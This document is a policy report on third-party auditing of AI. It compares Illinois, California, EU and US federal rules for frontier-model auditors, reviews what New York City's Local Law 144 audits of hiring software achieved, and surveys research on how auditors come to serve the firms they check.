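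Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it has to describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act entitles them only to a version "with redactions". Another provision exempts any unredacted copy held by officials from public records requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, even though the Act gives them no clear right to it.

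Almost any competent outsider may do the audit. An auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase that comes from accounting and has no settled meaning in frontier AI. It must also have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. An accountancy firm that has brought in such specialists before could qualify, and so could a research group like METR if it learned to audit a company's controls. No state body approves the choice, so the developer that pays the auditor also decides whether it is qualified.

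Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The Act lets the developer pay for the auditor's services but doesn't otherwise define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a firm that earns large consulting fees from a developer could also audit it. The Act also doesn't restrict people from leaving an auditor to work for a developer, or leaving a developer to work for an auditor. It relies on the report to disclose such conflicts.

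Auditors can see all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may make them read the documents on its premises and restrict their notes and copies. These are sensible precautions against theft, though they will also make it harder for an auditor to prove what a document said if the developer disputes a finding.

A developer that fails to get the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, according to Levi and colleagues. Even for the smallest company the law covers, the first penalty would be less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue. A published report of serious violations might well cost a developer more than the penalty for not getting audited.

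### California creates a register

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on September 9, 2026. The legislature changed them heavily during the summer, so early summaries are unreliable. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the final text of the registry law along with the official digests of earlier versions.

The state's Government Operations Agency must open an AI Auditor Registry by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct covered AI audits. Registration works like a license but requires no examination. Applicants give their contact details, the laws under which they audit, any certifications, and a description of themselves of up to 500 words. They also submit their operating procedure, which must name the standards they apply and explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate.

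The agency must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement by the state. Auditors must show their registration number on all advertising for covered audits, but the law does not require them to include the notice there. Many clients will probably see the number first and take it as state approval.

The law reserves only "covered" audits for registered auditors. These assess the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, so a firm that checks a developer's controls for meeting those requirements would probably have to register. A team that tests whether a model can write malicious software probably would not, unless the test formed part of a compliance audit. The most technical work on frontier models may therefore remain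 open to anyone.

California's AB 1405 requires registered auditors to keep their records for ten years and give each client a report covering the results, how to fix each deficiency, and whatever the auditor could not examine. It doesn't require anyone to publish the report. Illinois requires publication, though with redactions, so a report in California could be more candid but seen only by the client.

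AB 1405's independence rules are broader than those in Illinois. An auditor may not take on an audit if it has any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and it may not audit a system that it helped to design or operate. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such a relationship by itself. Unlike SB 315 and SB 813, AB 1405 doesn't explicitly ban fees that depend on the audit's result, but such a fee would probably conflict with the general rule.

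Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may investigate, remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to fix the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general. The law sets no fines of its own.

The registry may also be expensive. In August 2025, when the bill was simpler, the agency estimated that the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The law lets the agency set registration fees up to its reasonable costs. If 100 auditors registered and split the full estimated cost equally, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. That might put a small specialist out of business, though a large accountancy firm could pay it easily. The legislature could lower the fees by covering part of the cost from general funds.

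### How the ban on changing sides shrank

Earlier drafts of AB 1405 were stricter about people who move between auditors and the companies they audit.

| Version | Joining the client after an audit | Auditing a former employer |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced, February 2025 | Barred for 12 months | No specific rule |
| Amended, April 2025 | Barred for 12 months | Barred for 12 months |
| Enacted, September 2026 | Allowed once the audit is over | Barred for 12 months, for people who had a material role in the subject of the audit |

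At first, AB 1405's limits on job moves covered only auditors who left to join a client. In April 2025 the bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, accepted amendments that added a matching rule for people who moved from a client to an auditor. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) said the amendments would "further restrict the revolving door". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, said both rules were meant to prevent possible collusion.

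The enacted law forbids individuals from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the client while they are taking part in the audit. The ban ends with the audit, so an auditor could sign off on a developer's controls and ask the developer for a job a few days later. The rule about former employers survived in a narrower form. An engineer who built a developer's safety controls must wait a year before auditing them, but a colleague from the sales department does not have to. The official digest of the final bill mentions the ban on job-seeking but omits this 12-month rule, so someone who read only the digest would think it had been dropped too.

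The digests give no reason for the change, but they show that it was made in the same set of amendments as a partial exemption for licensed accountants, apparently after the start of July 2026. The new wording resembles a rule in the accountants' code of conduct that requires an audit team member who discusses possible employment with the client to leave the engagement. The drafters may have wanted AI auditors and accountants to follow similar rules, but this is a guess based on timing and wording. The amendments could have come together simply because legislators rewrote most of the bill at once.

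The old rules also had a drafting problem. They applied to an enrolled "AI auditor", which could be a person, a partnership or a corporation. Read literally, they might have barred an auditing company, but not its employees, from taking a job with its client. The new version distinguishes between the firm and the individuals who do the work. The drafters could have made this distinction and still kept the full year's wait.

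The amendments strengthened the bill in other ways. They added the ban on auditors reviewing their own work and the power to remove auditors from the registry. Earlier versions already required auditors to enroll before conducting a covered audit, but the enacted law also forbids unregistered people from offering or selling one. In exchange, the amendments delayed the start date from 2027 to 2029 and removed detailed rules on when auditors could disclose confidential information.

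### What the accountants won

Under AB 1405, accountants must register like other auditors and may not retaliate against employees who report violations. But the law treats licensed accountants and their firms as having met its independence rules if they follow the state's accountancy law and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' code of conduct and standards for this type of work. On similar terms, they may use their own form of report. If the agency decides that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back.

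In Abbott's terms, the exemption settles a dispute over jurisdiction. It lets accountants audit AI mostly under their own rules and their own regulator, while specialist AI auditors may register and do the same work for the same clients. This arrangement is not among Abbott's usual settlements, in which occupations typically divide tasks or clients rather than supervision.

The accountants' influence also shows in how the bill defines the work. AB 1405 originally covered any audit that a state statute required. The final version refers to internal controls, which accountants have long examined in companies' financial systems. That wording favors what Abbott would call the accountants' diagnosis, that the problem with an AI system is the company's lack of proper controls. An accountant is an obvious choice for that problem, but if nobody knows what the model will do, the company needs someone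 who can test it.

SB 813 went through similar changes. A June 2026 draft would have created a state commission on AI standards, with a seat for the president of the Board of Accountancy. In July the bill's author agreed to give a seat to a practicing accountant instead and to add internal controls to the definition of the basic standard, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final law omits the commission but still requires the agency to align its criteria with existing audit and assurance standards where practicable.

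It is less certain who asked for the exemption. The committee attributed some of the July amendments to unnamed stakeholders. Starbridge's *California Board of Accountancy Legislative Committee Legislative Committee Meeting*, an unsigned summary, says that a committee of the accountancy board discussed concerns about the standards and oversight of AI auditors who aren't certified public accountants. That discussion is consistent with an interest in the matter, but it is weak evidence of lobbying.

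There are good practical reasons for the exemption. Accountants already have to pass examinations, and they can lose their livelihood for misconduct. California has licensed them for 125 years (CalCPA, 2026). The Government Operations Agency has never disciplined an AI auditor and may take years to learn how. Without the exemption, accountants would also have to follow two sets of independence rules and work out what to do when they conflicted. That might keep large firms away when there are few auditors to choose from.

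The exemption is broader than this case requires, however. Accountants automatically satisfy the rule that the audit team must have the specialized expertise the job needs. The AICPA code has its own competence rule, so an accountant who knows nothing about language models can't simply accept the work. But accountancy regulators will judge any complaint, and they may be poorly placed to say whether a firm understood the model. Accountants also automatically satisfy any further professional standards that the agency adopts under the same list. If the agency brought back the 12-month wait that way, only specialist firms would have to observe it.

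### From a liability shield to an official title

The first version of SB 813, in March 2025, was much more ambitious. It would have let the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone, certification would have been a defense to a lawsuit unless the misconduct was intentional. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) gave the example of a company that notices serious problems in its certified self-driving cars but sends them out anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer.

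This proposal would have given private evaluators more legal power than any other described here. Each evaluator would have audited its own independence while competing for clients who wanted the protection. The committee warned that this competition would tempt evaluators to lower their standards.

Fathom, which openly sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of these bodies. It told the committee that it was one of probably only a handful of organizations with the necessary expertise. A coalition of opponents wondered whether any other American organization could meet the requirements. The occupations Wilensky studied usually sought legal protection after they had been doing the work for some time, whereas Fathom sought a share of the authority before there was any work to protect.

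The bill then lost its power in stages. After the April 2025 hearing, the defense became a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the digests of later versions, shows that the bill dropped this presumption when it replaced the attorney general with a state commission. It later replaced the commission with the Government Operations Agency. The Senate approved the final version by 37 votes to none.

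The enacted text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to publish its criteria and application process by January 1, 2028. Applicants explain their qualifications and propose the benchmarks and methods they would use. The agency considers whether the applicant can assess the risks of AI systems in operation, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is free of control by the companies it assesses. The agency also develops procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and must take account of dishonesty, bad work, and lapses in cybersecurity.

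An IVO may accept reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. It must be independent of the company in its operations and management. The law doesn't cap the share of an IVO's income that may come from a single client, but it does require that financial relationships not affect the IVO's judgment, so the agency could decide to set a limit. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any funding changes that bear on its independence.

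The agency must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how the systems work, and rivals may catch each other's attempts to weaken a standard. But all of the companies would benefit from criteria that produce lenient evaluators.

No company has to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant to the case but doesn't settle it. Developers' lawyers could presumably have offered an audit as evidence before the law, so an IVO mainly gains the title. The title's value will depend on whether insurers, courts and large customers start asking for it,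 much as the CPA title's value depended on clients before 1933.

### The argument that there was no profession to regulate

Business groups resisted audit requirements in California partly by arguing that AI auditing was undeveloped. In 2025 the Business Software Alliance called the field "immature", with no comprehensive standards for audits, no robust framework for auditors' conduct and too few resources. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other trade groups described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent" in a letter about AB 1405. They said auditors should be certified professionals who face legal and reputational consequences for misconduct and have a duty to protect clients' secrets.

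Their description was mostly fair, and by July 2026 their argument had been succeeding in the California legislature. Lawmakers removed an annual audit from the frontier safety law they passed in 2025, and removed audit requirements from bills on companion chatbots and on bias in health care. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that lawmakers mainly lacked a framework for deciding who could audit and what rules auditors should follow.

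AB 1405 was an attempt to establish a profession of AI auditors, but several of the same groups opposed it. They had specific complaints, such as that its whistleblower protections duplicated existing law. Still, if the state must wait for a profession to exist before requiring audits, and for it to mature before regulating the profession, developers can go a long time without an audit. The committee's 2025 analysis answered that firms such as Holistic AI and BABL AI already existed, largely because New York City had required audits of hiring software. It also cited a KPMG survey in which 91 percent of business leaders considered regular audits the most effective way to ensure ethical use of AI, though this is weaker evidence because KPMG sells audits.

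Auditors had their own reasons to support regulation, and one of them, Eticas, backed SB 813 alongside Fathom, child safety groups and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization. TechNet opposed the bill partly because other states were developing their own versions, including an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot program in Connecticut.

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill, the only one of the three laws that requires them to hire an auditor. Neither was listed as a supporter of SB 813 in July 2026. The Illinois audit applies only to companies with large revenues and largely tests whether they keep promises they wrote themselves, so leading developers may find it easier to accept than a state commission with its own standards. They may also have expected the Illinois law to help their case for a single federal law. Their support shows that the largest developers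 did not all share the trade groups' view that the auditors weren't ready.

### External evaluators in Europe

The European Union gives outside evaluators a role through its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers may sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that could pose systemic risks, signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to their own staff. A developer may skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through a full assessment, or if the developer looked for qualified evaluators early enough and couldn't find any.

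The second exception is for developers that cannot find an evaluator, since there may not be enough of them. The code suggests a public call that stays open for 20 business days as one way to search. A developer that finds nobody has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but can still release the model. That gives developers some reason to set demanding terms and then report that nobody met them.

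Under the code, evaluators qualify through subject expertise, technical skill and the ability to protect secrets. The code doesn't create a license or a register, and the developer appoints the evaluators, so European evaluators have less formal standing than California's will have. But the code calls for them to test the model itself, which none of the three American state laws clearly requires. Developers also promise to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access after a model's release, and not to retaliate against them for responsible testing.

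### What Congress might do

The American federal proposals differ on whether evaluators should be licensed private bodies, unlicensed private bodies or government employees. None had become law by early December 2026.

The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would require large developers to hire a licensed IVO twice a year to verify their compliance and assess whether their safety frameworks were adequate. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the IVOs, set their conflict-of-interest rules, receive their findings, and suspend or revoke the licenses of those that broke the rules. These IVOs would have far more standing than those in California, because the law would require developers to hire them and would bar unlicensed competitors. If the draft became law, Illinois might let developers follow it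 to comply with SB 315, which allows this for a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent and that requires independent audits at least as strict.

In 2024, Anthropic favored outside testing but thought it too early to say what a legal requirement should look like. By June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was comparing AI models to airplanes and calling for mandatory tests by qualified third parties. The company's framework that month would have required developers to engage an independent evaluator and give it access to their most capable models and an unredacted risk report. The evaluator would publish its own review and could criticize the developer's conduct, as long as it protected confidential information. Anthropic also suggested that the government explore licensing evaluators and provide public or pooled money so that they would not depend on any one developer.

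In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the bill would not require evaluators to have a license. The June framework had only proposed exploring a license, so the bill didn't strictly contradict it, but it would give officials less control over the choice of evaluator than the Obernolte and Trahan draft would. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was imprecise and would be rewritten.

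The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators, who would need neither a license nor a contract with the developer, inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The same article describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before the release of an advanced model and would treat a favorable evaluation mainly as evidence for the regulator. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also set up evaluations, but without binding federal safety standards for a model to meet.

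## What happened when New York City required audits of hiring software?

New York City has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023, whereas the first audits under the Illinois law may not appear until late 2028. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), the city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Unlike American accountants, New York's algorithm auditors had few schools, examinations or codes of conduct when the law began requiring audits.

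### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, classify or recommend candidates for a job or promotion. Employers may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year.

The city's 2023 rules considerably narrowed the law's scope. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to override conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. Two employers could therefore buy the same résumé-screening software, and only one would need an audit. The other might say that its recruiters give the score no more weight than the cover letter, and an outsider would have trouble proving otherwise.

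The auditor must compare how the tool treats men and women, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two, such as Asian women. The employer must post a summary of the results on the employment section of its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Local Law 144 sets no passing score, so an employer whose tool heavily favors one group can comply by publishing the figures, although other discrimination laws still apply. According to Cunningham and Witt (2026), a separate employment law in Illinois has directly prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026.

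The rules define an independent auditor as a person or group "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" about the audit. They exclude anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. They also exclude anyone who, during the audit, works for or has a financial interest in the vendor or an employer that uses the tool. An auditor could still join the vendor soon after the audit ends. The definition doesn't specifically restrict selling the client other services, and it doesn't require any training, examination or experience.

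### The impact ratio and what it leaves out

The audit's main result is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants, the women's impact ratio is 40 percent divided by 50 percent, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring procedure puts a group at a disadvantage. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 doesn't require anyone to meet it.

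A good ratio can hide bias in particular jobs, because auditors may pool data from different positions and employers. In this invented example, one tool screens applicants for two kinds of work.

| Job | White applicants advanced | Black applicants advanced | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6, for white applicants |
| Finance | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6, for Black applicants |
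| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes a Stanford study of 4 million applications for 1,700 positions, all screened by one vendor's tool. The researchers found that 26 percent of Black applicants had applied for at least one position where the tool's selection rate for Black applicants fell short of the four-fifths rule. This shortfall did not show up in the vendor's overall averages.

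For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Few employers interview half their applicants, however. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's is 0.25.

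Missing data can matter as much. The earlier example had 100 men and 100 women, but there might also have been 25 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 25 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 125, or 32 percent, and their ratio would be 0.64 instead of 0.8. If all 25 were women whom the tool advanced, the women's selection rate would be slightly higher than the men's. The auditor has to report how many people the calculation left out but doesn't have to estimate how leaving them out affected the ratio.

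The required audit also ignores age and disability, and it doesn't test whether the people the tool prefers do the job any better.

### Why a missing audit proved nothing

To find out what a job seeker could learn from the law, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes per employer. Most of the employers came from a list of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so the sample leaned toward professional jobs. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the searches had missed.

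They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

The students found no published audit for about 95 percent of the employers, but Wright and colleagues explain why nobody could know how many of these were breaking the law. An employer might not use such software, or might have decided that its software fell outside the definition. It might be waiting for an auditor, never have heard of the law, have put the report somewhere hard to find, or have withheld a bad result. Notices were even harder to count, because employers may send them by email or post, and the students did not submit applications. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can confirm that an employer has complied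 but not that it hasn't.

Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it had stopped using its tools for New York jobs. Another had published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

The law also gave employers a reason not to publish their audits. The researchers calculated that an employer could owe at most $547,500 for a year of violations, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published audit with poor ratios might help the people suing. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports they found, only nine were below 0.8. The reports can't show whether the tools were mostly fair by this measure or employers were publishing mostly favorable results.

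### How auditors handled data, independence and standards

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of the auditors liked the spirit of the law but did not think it worked well. One compared the law to the first pancake, which is "always pretty awful".

The auditors' most practical problem was getting data. The law binds the employer, but the vendor that built the tool often holds the records, and some vendors refused to release them or pointed to confidentiality agreements. One auditor described having to be aggressive with a vendor to get the data. Some clients had never recorded applicants' race or sex, and a few thought this meant their tools could not be biased. The rules don't allow auditors to guess the missing data, but interviewees said people did it anyway, often from applicants'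 names. One client had assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the population is.

The auditors also had a lot of freedom in choosing the data. One said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The interviewees said they would not do this, but a reader of the published table could not tell whether an auditor had done so.

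Interviewees disagreed about what independence meant. Some employers had reportedly used their own staff to do the audits, reasoning that another department counted as independent. Many of the outside auditors already had a relationship with the client. Some thought it was proper to advise clients on fixing their tools, and one said that working closely with clients on their data made the audit better. Others pointed out that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to companies they audit. For this reason, two interviewees who helped companies prepare for audits refused to call themselves auditors. They also found that advisory work paid better than the audit, which a client needs only once a year.

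The interviewees prepared clients for audits, conducted them, advised on what to do about the results, or certified that someone else had done the audit properly, and some did more than one of these. People in each role had their own idea of what made an auditor legitimate. They cited backgrounds in statistics, software engineering, human resources and occupational psychology. One firm followed ISAE 3000, the accountants' assurance standard, along with draft criteria from a competitor that was also in the study. Eticas automated the work. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe its software for meeting the New York requirements and offer their experience to other governments drafting similar laws.

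The study can't show how common any of this was. Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations, and some of the firms with published audits declined. But the auditors had little to gain by admitting that their results were easy to manipulate, so that part of their testimony is fairly convincing.

### Did the audits become more alike?

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting the audits that employers and vendors had published by early November 2024. They found 44 reports by 11 auditors, containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. Three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, had produced more than half of the reports. The market created by the law was small. The researchers found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, and they found 2024 successors to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

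The published audits looked alike because the city prescribed the groups and the ratio, but auditors did not all calculate the ratio the same way. The city's formula divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no impact ratio can exceed 1. Yet 54 percent of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. A common report format is therefore weak evidence that audits are comparable.

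When an employer has too few real records, the rules let the auditor use test data. In some cases the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which reveals nothing about how the tool treats anyone. In another case, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. One auditing firm gave "passed" verdicts even when most applicants' demographic data was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed anyone.

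They also found more low ratios than Wright and colleagues had. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because an audit can contain more than 20 ratios and is included in the 53 percent even if only one of them is low. More ratios might be below 0.8 than the audits show, because 83 percent of the audits were missing some demographic data. Where auditors disclosed how much was missing, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if every applicant with missing data had belonged to the group whose ratio was being calculated, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is an extreme assumption. If those applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28 percent.

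### The Comptroller's audit and what followed

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. When the state's auditors called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

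City staff had not used their enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including staff training, written procedures and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt told employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. Their post appeared on the blog of DCI Consulting, which sells these audits, but expecting stronger enforcement was reasonable.

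As of mid-2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law. Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, took over the department in 2026 with a bigger budget, more staff and a new data division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm lists algorithmic decisions among his priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's strategy for AI emphasized enforcing existing laws. The City Council has meanwhile ordered a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees, through the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026).

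### What went wrong

Employers' discretion over whether the law applied to them probably did the most damage, because it kept the market for audits small and made violations hard to identify. Groves and colleagues found that this discretion followed lobbying by vendors for a narrower definition of the software covered, and that civil society groups had warned that the words "substantially assist" would let employers excuse themselves. Many of the employers that said the law did not apply may have been right, but this is a flaw in the law, since they could have been using the same software as a company that needed an audit.

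Weak enforcement made this worse. The Comptroller's staff found likely problems in published audits, so the city could have done much more without any new powers. But better-trained inspectors would still have to find out how much weight a recruiter gives a score, and employers can change that weight or describe it differently.

The narrow metric was a separate failure. Even if every employer had complied, the thousands of public tables could still have missed bias in individual jobs. The audits would then have been a fairly pure case of decoupling, in which a formal check is in place but hiring stays much the same.

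The auditors deserve some of the blame, especially those who used random scores or declared on thin evidence that a tool had passed. But Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small part of the problems they found to rule-breaking. Careful auditors could follow every rule and still produce an uninformative report. The law also put its duties on employers, so no official had the job of striking off careless auditors, which California's new registry will allow. New York's mandate gave auditors paying clients but did little to reward better work.

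### How far the case extends to frontier models

New York City has thousands of employers, and nobody knows how many use a covered tool. Illinois will regulate a few prominent companies that meet numerical thresholds, so a frontier developer will find it much harder to claim that the law doesn't apply. The developer also builds the model itself, so its auditor won't have to get the data from a separate vendor. But the developer writes its own safety framework, which gives it discretion over what the audit covers, though not over whether to have one.

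Auditors of frontier models also have a harder technical job. New York's auditors had a formula backed by decades of employment law and, in most cases, records of real decisions, yet they calculated the ratio in different ways. No comparable formula exists for whether a model would help someone attack a power grid. Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses the New York law to show how much a mandate can leave to the auditor, including how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. These decisions matter more for a frontier model because a mistaken audit could contribute to a catastrophe, a greater harm than people missing out on jobs they should have had.

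## How do checkers come to serve the organizations they check?

In New York, the companies that sold or used hiring software chose its auditors, paid them and often controlled the data. Accountants, credit raters and pollution auditors have worked under similar arrangements for decades, and researchers have measured the effect on their reports.

### Five routes to capture

An organization can capture its checker in at least five ways. It may choose and pay the checker, or control what the checker sees. Staff may move between them. The two may share so much training and outlook that they miss the same things. Checkers may also help write the rules for their own work, and write them to suit themselves.

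The most obvious reason is that the organizations pay their checkers. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* traces many of accounting's problems to companies hiring, paying and sometimes firing their own auditors. Clients are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, according to research that Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) review in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. Auditors may also hope to sell their clients other services, which by 1999 brought the major accounting firms 66 percent of their revenue and 70 percent of their profits. Studies disagree about whether large consulting fees made audits worse.

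A checker that nobody can buy may still depend on the organization it checks for its facts. Credit rating agencies, for example, use the figures that companies report without auditing them, as Herpfer and Maturana note in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (2025). Volkswagen installed devices that could detect when its cars were being tested and change how they ran, according to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*. The test results could therefore favor Volkswagen even if the laboratories were strict.

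An auditor who hopes to work for a client has a personal reason to please its managers, whatever the audit firm's policy. Moore and colleagues say that American auditors join their clients far more often than clients' staff join auditors, and that few things build a common identity as well as exchanging people. Their evidence that these moves affect auditors' judgment is indirect. It comes from experiments in which people favored members of their own group, even when the group was trivial, and interpreted ambiguous information in favor of a party they had only a superficial tie to.

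*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Pierce and Snyder, which found that vehicle inspectors who changed stations adopted the new station's usual pass rate. These inspectors moved between checkers, not from a checker to a client. But if people adapt this quickly to a new workplace, an auditor who used to work for the client may be less of a worry than one who hopes to work there next.

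Shared training can produce capture even when the auditor expects no reward. If an auditor and a client's finance director learned accounting at the same firm, both may regard the same aggressive practice as normal. DiMaggio and Powell described this kind of normative pressure, which is hard to remove because the same training makes the auditor competent. Several older studies that Moore and colleagues cite found that auditors were less independent and made worse decisions the longer they had worked with a client.

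Checkers can shape their own rules by lobbying, as the accounting industry did. In June 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed to ban auditors from selling clients several kinds of consulting. The industry persuaded 46 members of Congress to write to or call the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, and some of them threatened the agency's funding. The large accounting firms and their trade association gave more than $38 million in political contributions between 1989 and 2001. Levitt settled for a rule that let auditors keep consulting if their clients disclosed the fees, and he later called the compromise the biggest mistake of his time at the SEC.

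The industry had also supported a 1995 law that reduced auditors' liability in securities fraud cases. Before then, investors could recover all their losses from an auditor if a bankrupt client could not pay. The law generally limited the auditor to paying for the share of the losses it was responsible for. Moore and colleagues argue that such campaigns follow a cycle. A small, organized group wins favorable rules while few people are watching, goes too far and causes a scandal, accepts some reform, and returns to lobbying once public anger fades.

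### Bias without bribery

Moore and colleagues think deliberate corruption is the exception among auditors. They use the term "moral seduction" for a gradual build-up of pressures that slants professionals' conclusions without their noticing. Economists, by contrast, had usually modeled an auditor as choosing between doing an honest audit and colluding with the client.

Checkers come to serve the organizations they check partly by scrutinizing unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence. Suppose a client's largest customer is late with a payment, and the auditor has to judge whether it will ever pay. An auditor who wants to keep the client may accept a reassuring letter from the customer but ask for a second opinion on an unfavorable credit report. Asking for a second opinion looks like ordinary professional care, so the auditor has no reason to feel dishonest.

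The form of an audit makes this worse. People are more willing to approve a biased proposal from someone else than to make one themselves, and an auditor's main task is to approve or reject accounts the client has prepared. An auditor who had to estimate the figures independently might be more careful.

Small concessions can also grow. In an example from Moore and colleagues, an auditor lets a client use an accounting practice that the rules barely allow. The next year the client goes slightly beyond the rules, but objecting would raise the question of why the auditor accepted the earlier accounts. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth year the auditor and client are hiding the violation together. At each stage the auditor can avoid a certain, immediate loss by risking a much larger one later, and people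 tend to take that gamble.

Conflicts of interest may distort auditors' private judgments as well as their reports. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) compared people's public statements with their private judgments. Ties to an interested party influenced both, even when people had clear incentives to be objective. The participants apparently believed their own biased assessments.

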